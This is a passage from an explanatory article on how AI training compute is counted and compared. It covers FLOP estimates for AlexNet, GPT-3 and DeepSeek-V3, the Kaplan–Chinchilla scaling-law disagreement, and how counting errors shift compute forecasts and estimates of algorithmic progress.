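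Extending the model's context took another 119,000 chip-hours and post-training took 5,000, bringing the total to 2.788 million. If those stages ran at the same speed, they would raise the operation count by 5%, to 3.4×10^24 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's list. The total excludes earlier research and experiments, as well as the compute used for the DeepSeek-R1 models whose reasoning DeepSeek-V3 learned to imitate during post-training.

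Copying errors can be much larger than any of these differences. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a study of automated research reports, describes a statement that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours to train, a thousand times the real number. A human annotator accepted the statement, but an automated checker caught the mistake. Dividing by the number of chips also exposes it, since 2.788 billion chip-hours on 2,048 chips would take 155 years.

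### What the three figures show together

| Model | Release | Counting operations (FLOP) | From chip time (FLOP) | Main number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7×10^17 | 5.0×10^17 | 32-bit |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | – | 16-bit |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | 3.8×10^24 | 8-bit |

GPT-3 used about 670,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, and DeepSeek-V3 used about 10 times as much as GPT-3. But DeepSeek-V3 used roughly as many chip-hours as GPT-3 (an inferred 2.8 million), so a chart of chip-hours would show almost no growth between them.

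Training compute grew 1.7× a year from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V3. Using the mistaken figure of 6.0×10^25 for DeepSeek-V3 would raise the calculated rate to 3.1× a year. Neither rate is an estimate of the trend in frontier models, because GPT-3 was the largest language model of its time and DeepSeek-V3 used much less compute than the largest runs of 2024.

Number formats moderately affect the growth rate over the full twelve years. The unweighted figures grow 3.6× a year from AlexNet to DeepSeek-V3. Weighting each operation by its bit length would double AlexNet's figure relative to GPT-3's and nearly halve DeepSeek-V3's, which would lower the rate to about 3.2×.

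### How to compare any two runs

1. **Collect the raw inputs.** For each run, note the active parameters, the tokens or examples processed (including repeats), the type and number of chips, the hours and the number format. Convert every published total to FLOP, after checking whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two.

2. **Set one boundary.** Decide whether to include base models, reinforcement learning, generated data and discarded runs, and apply the decision to both models. If the information exists for only one of them, leave that stage out of both and mention the omission.

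3. **Use one method for the main figures.** Operation counts are preferable if both developers disclose enough. Treat attention the same way in both, and add it to both if either model has a long context.

4. **Check each figure against chip time.** Divide the operation count by the chip-seconds and the peak speed. A result of 30–50% of the dense 16-bit peak is normal for a large language model, and anything above 100% of the peak for the format used is impossible. A low result needs a closer look but isn't necessarily wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% once the slow periods after restarts are included. It advises readers to match the way tokens are counted and the phases covered before comparing such percentages.

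5. **Work out the uncertainty of the ratio.** Independent errors combine in a ratio as they do within a single chip-time estimate, so two figures that are each good to a factor of 3 give a ratio good to a factor of 4.7. Errors that the two figures share, such as leaving out the same small operations, mostly cancel.

6. **Don't rank runs that are closer than the error.** *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Google's LaMDA at 5.5×10^23 FLOP and DeepMind's Gopher at slightly less, both by the 6ND rule. Epoch AI's list puts LaMDA at 3.6×10^23 and Gopher at 6.3×10^23. The order of the two models depends on the source, so neither list is good evidence that one run was larger than the other.

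## How do counting conventions change scaling laws and forecasts?

Counting errors barely visible on a chart of compute over time can still change the conclusions researchers draw from compute figures. The best-known case is a disagreement about how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. Since C ≈ 6ND, the same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the optimal number of parameters grows as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind put both exponents at about 0.50 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

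*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman et al., 2024) states that the 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. The 2022 results favour about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens for the same compute.

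### The gap over a 1,000-fold rise in compute

At 10^21 FLOP, the two laws still give similar optimal model sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated 4.68 billion parameters from the 2020 law and 2.86 billion from their own. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The table extends both calculations to 1,000 times as much compute. The optimal size grows by a factor of 1,000^0.73 = 155 under the 2020 law and 1,000^0.50 = 32 under the Hoffmann law.

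| | Exponent 0.73 | Exponent 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters at 10^21 FLOP | 4.68 billion | 2.86 billion |
| Tokens at 10^21 FLOP | 36 billion | 58 billion |
| Parameters at 10^24 FLOP | 725 billion | 90 billion |
| Tokens at 10^24 FLOP | 230 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter at 10^24 FLOP | 0.3 | 20 |

The recommended sizes differ by a factor of 1.6 at the start and 8 at the end. A larger experiment also supported the lower exponent. Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) used about the same training compute, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

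### How a missing matrix bends the line

Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary matrices out of the parameter count N because models of different depths then followed a single trend. They also left the output layer's operations out of the compute estimate C. These omissions hardly matter for a large model, but in a small one the vocabulary matrix can have more parameters than the rest of the model combined. This is because, if depth grows in step with width, the number of parameters in the layers grows with the cube of the width, while a vocabulary matrix grows only in proportion to the width.

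The two teams also studied models of different sizes. The 2020 models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and many had fewer than 100 million. Most of the 2022 models had more than 500 million.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out the effect of the omission mathematically. They started from the 2022 formula for the loss,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

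where E is the loss that no amount of training removes and the other letters are fitted constants. If N counts all parameters, setting D = C/(6N) and minimising the loss gives a best N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). Pearce and Song then fitted the relation between total parameters and the count without embeddings, n, to the Chinchilla team's models:

N = n + 47,491 · n^(1/3)

At n = 10 million, the vocabulary matrix holds half of all parameters. At a billion it holds less than 5%.

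Counting compute as 6nD understates the compute used to train small models. At a low compute budget, the best choice therefore appears to be a very small model trained on a lot of text. The undercount is proportionally smaller for larger models, so the best size seems to rise faster with compute than it really does. On a logarithmic chart, the true relation between the best n and 6nD is a curve, so its slope depends on the range of model sizes studied. The table gives the slope from Pearce and Song's formula at several sizes.

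| Parameters without embeddings | Share of all parameters | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 4% | 0.83 |
| 10^6 | 17% | 0.96 |
| 10^7 | 49% | 0.85 |
| 10^8 | 82% | 0.61 |
| 10^9 | 95% | 0.54 |
| 10^10 | 99% | 0.52 |

A later analysis imitated the 2020 study by simulating training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitting a straight line to the best ones. The exponent was 0.74 with the constants from the 2022 paper and 0.78 with corrected constants. Both are close to the 2020 study's 0.73, although the simulated models followed a scaling law with an exponent of about 0.5.

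They also trained five real models, each with between 0.8 and 4.6 million total parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. These models are tiny, but they isolate the effect well because both exponents come from the same training runs and only the count changed.

Omitting the embeddings also affects the relation between loss and compute. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit at a fixed batch size, loss falls as C^(−0.057). In the 2022 law with the corrected constants, the loss above the floor E falls as C^(−0.178). When Pearce and Song simulated data from the 2022 law, dropped the embeddings and fitted a curve without a floor, loss fell as C^(−0.069). Most of the apparent threefold difference came from the choice of model sizes, the exclusion of embeddings and the lack of a floor in the formula.

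### Repeating the 2020 experiments

Porian and colleagues trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two text collections and analysed more than 900 runs. They began with a setup close to the 2020 one and corrected it one step at a time. The table gives their results for RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages.

| Setup | Exponent | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
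|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.835 | 8–1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 9–232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 7–50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 10–39 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 14–16 |

The first correction changes only what is counted, by including the output layer. Leaving that layer out had reduced the smallest model's parameter count from 5.2 million to 0.33 million (94%), but the largest model's by only 8%.

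The other causes come from the training itself. Warmup is the start of a run, when the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, rises to its full value. In 2020 it lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. Small models on small budgets should have finished training before then, but they needed extra text to get through warmup, so low budgets seemed to require more tokens than they should have. The fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens also hurt small models, which got only a few hundred updates. For the last row, the researchers tuned the batch size, the learning rate and a setting of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights.

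Gradually decaying the learning rate over a run improves the final loss but explains little of the disagreement, although Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed it. Matching the decay to each run's length lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final experiment reached 0.50 with no decay. Pearce and Song found that the same change raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49.

Porian and colleagues found that counting the output layer accounted for 38% of the gap in exponents on RefinedWeb (0.129 of a total fall of 0.338) and 48% on OpenWebText2. These shares could change if the corrections were made in a different order. Pearce and Song give counting a larger role, but they set out to explain an exponent of 0.73, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered from their raw 2020 figure of 0.88 by estimating the effect of their large batches. The two studies agree that counting is the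 largest single cause. I trust Porian and colleagues' estimate of its share more, because their compute budgets were about 1,000 times larger and they tested the other causes directly.

Two of the 2020 errors nearly cancelled in the curve of loss against compute. Poor training settings made the loss of small models too high, while leaving out the output layer made their compute count too low. Porian and colleagues' first and last curves almost overlap, although they imply very different model sizes. A good fit between loss and compute is therefore weak evidence that either quantity is right.

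### An optimizer that stopped early

The 2022 paper's own estimates of the exponent also differed. Taking the best points from training curves gave 0.50, and comparing model sizes at fixed budgets gave 0.49. Fitting the loss formula to all the runs gave 0.46, with an interval of only 0.454 to 0.455.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 usable data points from a chart in the original Chinchilla paper by reading each dot's position and colour. Refitting the formula to these points gave 0.513, in line with the other two methods. They estimated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs, while the original paper described just over 400.

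In this case, the problems came from fitting and rounding rather than counting. The fitting software stopped before it found the best values because the paper averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone raises the data term of the loss by 13% for a dataset of 10^11 tokens.

The effect on recommended model size was still large. At Gopher's budget of 5.76×10^23 FLOP, the original fit gives 40 billion parameters and the corrected fit gives 72 billion. With 1,000 times more compute, the ratio between the two would grow from 1.8 to 2.6.

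### Operations per token instead of parameters

The Chinese company DeepSeek looked for a measure of size that avoids some of these problems. By Porian and colleagues' account, its 2024 scaling study compared three definitions and got the best predictions for large models from one that includes attention and leaves out the output layer. Written as operations per token, M, this is

M = 6n + 12 × layers × width × context length, and C = M · D.

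Here n is again the parameter count without the vocabulary matrices. M has a clear advantage when context lengths differ, because models with equal parameter counts can then need different amounts of compute per token.

The definition of M still matters for small models. The table compares four ways of counting for the smallest and largest models that Porian and colleagues trained, with a context of 2,048 tokens. The last row counts attention only to earlier tokens.

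| What the count includes | Smallest model (FLOP per token) | Largest model (FLOP per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers only, as in 2020 | 2.0×10^6 | 5.0×10^9 |
| Layers and output layer | 3.1×10^7 | 5.4×10^9 |
| Layers and attention, as DeepSeek counts | 9.1×10^6 | 6.1×10^9 |
| Layers, attention and output layer | 3.5×10^7 | 6.0×10^9 |

DeepSeek's measure is within 2% of the full count for the largest model, partly because two errors cancel. It leaves out the output layer but counts attention to later tokens, which the model never uses. For the smallest model, the measure is too low by a factor of nearly four.

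Adding attention to the compute count made little difference to Porian and colleagues' exponents. It raised every model's compute by 10–21%, and a percentage error that is nearly the same at all model sizes has almost no effect on a fitted exponent.

The label "non-embedding parameters" is also ambiguous. Pearce and Song list seven scaling studies that use non-embedding parameters or compute and three that use totals. But Porian and colleagues report that one of the seven, a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues, includes the output layer. Porian and colleagues also include it, and still get an exponent of 0.50. Unlike the input embedding, the output layer takes arithmetic, so readers need to know whether the count includes it. Pearce and Song recommend reporting total parameters and total compute.

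### What later studies add

More recent work suggests that the 2022 result is fairly robust to how parameters are counted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* repeated the analysis with different interpretations of the models' parameter counts and found no meaningful change in the best ratio of tokens to parameters. It also tested deliberately distorted counts and found that additive and systematic errors affected the result most, and could make the ratio vary with compute where it had not before. Leaving out the vocabulary matrices is an error of this kind, because they make up a smaller share of the parameters as models grow. The 2022 study avoided it by including those matrices in both its parameter counts and its compute.

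The choice of runs also affects the fit. If every model in a study trains on, say, 20 tokens per parameter, N and D rise together and the fit cannot easily separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to runs at a single ratio and used them to predict runs at other ratios. On average, the 2022 formula explained 78% of the variation and the 2020 formula explained 50%. In some of the 2020-style fits, however, two of the constants never moved from their starting values, so part of the difference may come from the fitting procedure.

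The 2022 formula may also need revising. It adds separate terms for model size and data, while the 2020 formula combines them inside a single power. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that draws on both. Fitted to an L-shaped selection of runs, the 2022 formula had an error of 9.8 on the most distant predictions, compared with 1.6 for the new law. With the full set of runs, the errors were 2.5 and 2.3. Using a wide spread of model sizes and token counts therefore improved the 2022 formula's predictions about as much as switching to the new law did.

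### From a compute error to a date

Forecasts of compute are easier to analyse than scaling laws. If compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a target C* after

t = log(C*/C₀) / log g years.

Multiplying the starting point or the target by k moves the predicted date by log k / log g years. Overstating the starting point makes the date too early, while overstating the target makes it too late. A mistake that inflates both by the same factor cancels out. The table gives the shift in months.

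| Growth per year | k = 1.25 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.7 | 5.2 | 17 |
| 4× | 1.9 | 6.0 | 20 |
| 3× | 2.4 | 7.6 | 25 |
| 1.41× (Moore's law) | 7.7 | 24 | 80 |

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* has a misprint in an appendix table, which lists 1.26×10^24 FLOP as the best budget for a model with 175 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens. 6ND gives 1.26×10^25. If training compute grows 5× a year, a forecaster who used the printed number would expect developers to reach that budget 17 months too early.

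Unlike an error in the starting point, an error in the growth rate shifts a forecast more the further away the target is. A target 1,000 times today's level is 52 months away if compute grows 5× a year and 60 months away if it grows 4×. This 8-month difference is larger than the effect of doubling the starting point.

### How many models will pass a threshold?

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates how many models regulators' compute thresholds will cover. It first projects the largest training run in a given year from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010. Finally, it draws that year's models from the distribution and counts those above the threshold.

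In the median scenario, training compute grows 4.6× a year and 235 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The count is 61 in the scenario where investment stalls and 528 in the one where it booms.

When training compute grows 4.6× a year, a factor-of-two error in every compute estimate shifts the projection by about five and a half months. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP roughly doubles each year in Epoch AI's median scenario, so the error would change the count at a given date by nearly 40%. Kumar and Manning's forecast is less sensitive. Its medians for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26, so a tenfold change in the threshold changes the count by a factor of two, and a twofold error in compute would change it by about a quarter. The error's effect on either count is small compared with the ninefold range between Epoch AI's scenarios.

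The definition of a model can matter as much. Epoch AI counts distinct training runs, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which builds on it, as one model. A regulation that counted each released variant separately would cover more models. The projection also includes only notable models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable.

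Compute errors also affect these forecasts through the growth rate. Kumar and Manning assume that total AI compute grows about 4.1× a year. This is a weighted average of an outside estimate of 3.4× and the growth in the combined compute of notable models from 2017 to 2023, which was 6.3× a year. They give the outside estimate three times as much weight, a choice they acknowledge is subjective. If counting conventions changed over those years, the 6.3× figure partly reflects that change.

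An error that affects all models equally doesn't change how many pass a threshold set relative to the largest run. Kumar and Manning use such a threshold and expect a steady 14 to 16 models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run so far. But these counts depend heavily on the compute estimate for that one run. For 2023, they take Gemini Ultra's 5×10^25 FLOP as the maximum, so the band begins at 5×10^24. If Gemini Ultra actually used half as much compute, the band would begin at 2.5×10^24 and include more models.

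### Timelines built on compute milestones

Some forecasts go further and treat an amount of compute as a sign that AI will reach a certain ability, or a limit. In an early example from 2020, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their scaling laws must eventually conflict. With the best use of compute C, loss would fall as C^(−0.050). But data would grow only as about C^0.26, which would stop the loss from falling faster than about C^(−0.03). The two curves crossed near 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6×10^23 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance near this point, but warned that its location was uncertain by an order of magnitude either way.

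The predicted ceiling depended on the disputed exponent for how data grow with compute. If data grow as C^0.50 instead, the lower limit that data set on the loss falls as C^(−0.0475), almost as fast as the predicted loss, and the conflict between the two nearly disappears. Grok 4's estimated training compute is about 580 times the level at which the two were predicted to cross.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" uses comparisons with biological processes to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system. Epoch AI used its 2022 dataset to project when training runs would reach these amounts. It assumed that compute would keep doubling about every six months for roughly 8 to 18 years, then slow toward the pace of Moore's law. The projection reached the median anchor, 10^34.36 FLOP, in August 2046, with a 95% interval from 2039 to 2060. It reached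 the lowest anchor in 2030 and the highest in 2072.

How far a counting error moves the forecast date depends on how fast compute is growing when it reaches the target. In the 2040s, this projection has compute growing only about 1.9× a year, so a tenfold error in the anchor would move the date by about three and a half years rather than 17 months. The assumption about when growth slows matters even more. If compute kept growing 5× a year from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP, it would reach the median anchor in 2036, ten years sooner.

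The projection put the largest run in 2025 at 10^25.9 FLOP, or 7.9×10^25. The largest known run was around 5×10^25 FLOP when that year began and 5×10^26 by July. The projection was about right for January and too low by a factor of six for July, so a forecast that names only a year is hard to score when compute grows this quickly.

Epoch AI presented the dates as an extrapolation, not its best guess. One key reason was that Moore's law might break down over the next few decades. The dates also don't account for improvements in algorithms.

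### How estimates of algorithmic progress inherit the errors

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose a 2020 model took 10^23 FLOP and a 2023 model matched it with 10^22. The requirement fell tenfold in three years, or by half every 11 months. If the later figure left out half of the true compute, the requirement really fell only fivefold, or by half every 16 months. If instead someone had calculated the later figure from a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters and overstated it tenfold, the published data would show no progress.

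*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the trend from about 230 models released between 2012 and 2023. It added time to the 2022 loss formula by giving each model "effective" parameter and token counts that grow exponentially with its publication date. Since C ≈ 6ND, the growth rates of these two counts add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Across the paper's statistical models, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

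Gradual changes in counting would alter this rate only slightly, by far less than the statistical uncertainty. Halving every 8 months is a slope of 0.45 orders of magnitude per year. If compute figures drifted by a factor of two over six years, the slope would change by 0.05 either way, and the halving time would be between 7.2 and 9 months.

The scaling exponent can matter more, because it is used to convert a lower loss into an equivalent amount of compute. If a new method cuts the loss by 5%, the gain is equivalent to using 2.5 times the compute with the 2020 study's exponent of 0.057, but 2.1 times with Pearce and Song's simulated version of that exponent, 0.069.

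A more basic dispute is whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. Ho and colleagues extrapolate their trend to calculate that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to using about 22,000 times more compute. They also note that no comparison in their data shows a gain even half that large, and that some improvements may work only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces most of the gains to two changes of this kind, the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data.

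The second of these is the correction from the 2020 exponent to the 2022 one, so its value can be calculated at each scale. The table uses the loss formula fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues to show how much less compute a model with the best balance needs to match one built to the 2020 recommendation.

| Compute spent under the 2020 law | Saving from the best balance |
|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.1× |
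| 10^24 FLOP | 3.9× |
| 10^26 FLOP | 17× |

The last figure is extrapolated well beyond the data behind the formula. Still, the same discovery helps almost not at all in a small experiment and a great deal in a frontier run. Someone who measured its benefit at one scale and applied the result at another could be wrong by a factor of ten.

The existing data do not settle whether gains depend on scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their model in which the scaling exponents change, which is one way gains could depend on scale. These versions predicted held-out results about as well as the version with a steady rate of gains.

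Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale matters more for long-range forecasts than most counting errors. If the compute required for a given level of performance halved steadily every 8 months from 2022 onward, the median anchor in Epoch AI's projection would move forward from 2046 to about 2032. With a halving every 22 months, the slow end of the interval, it would move to about 2038. If the gains depend on scale, neither date is reliable, because algorithmic progress would slow whenever growth in training compute did.
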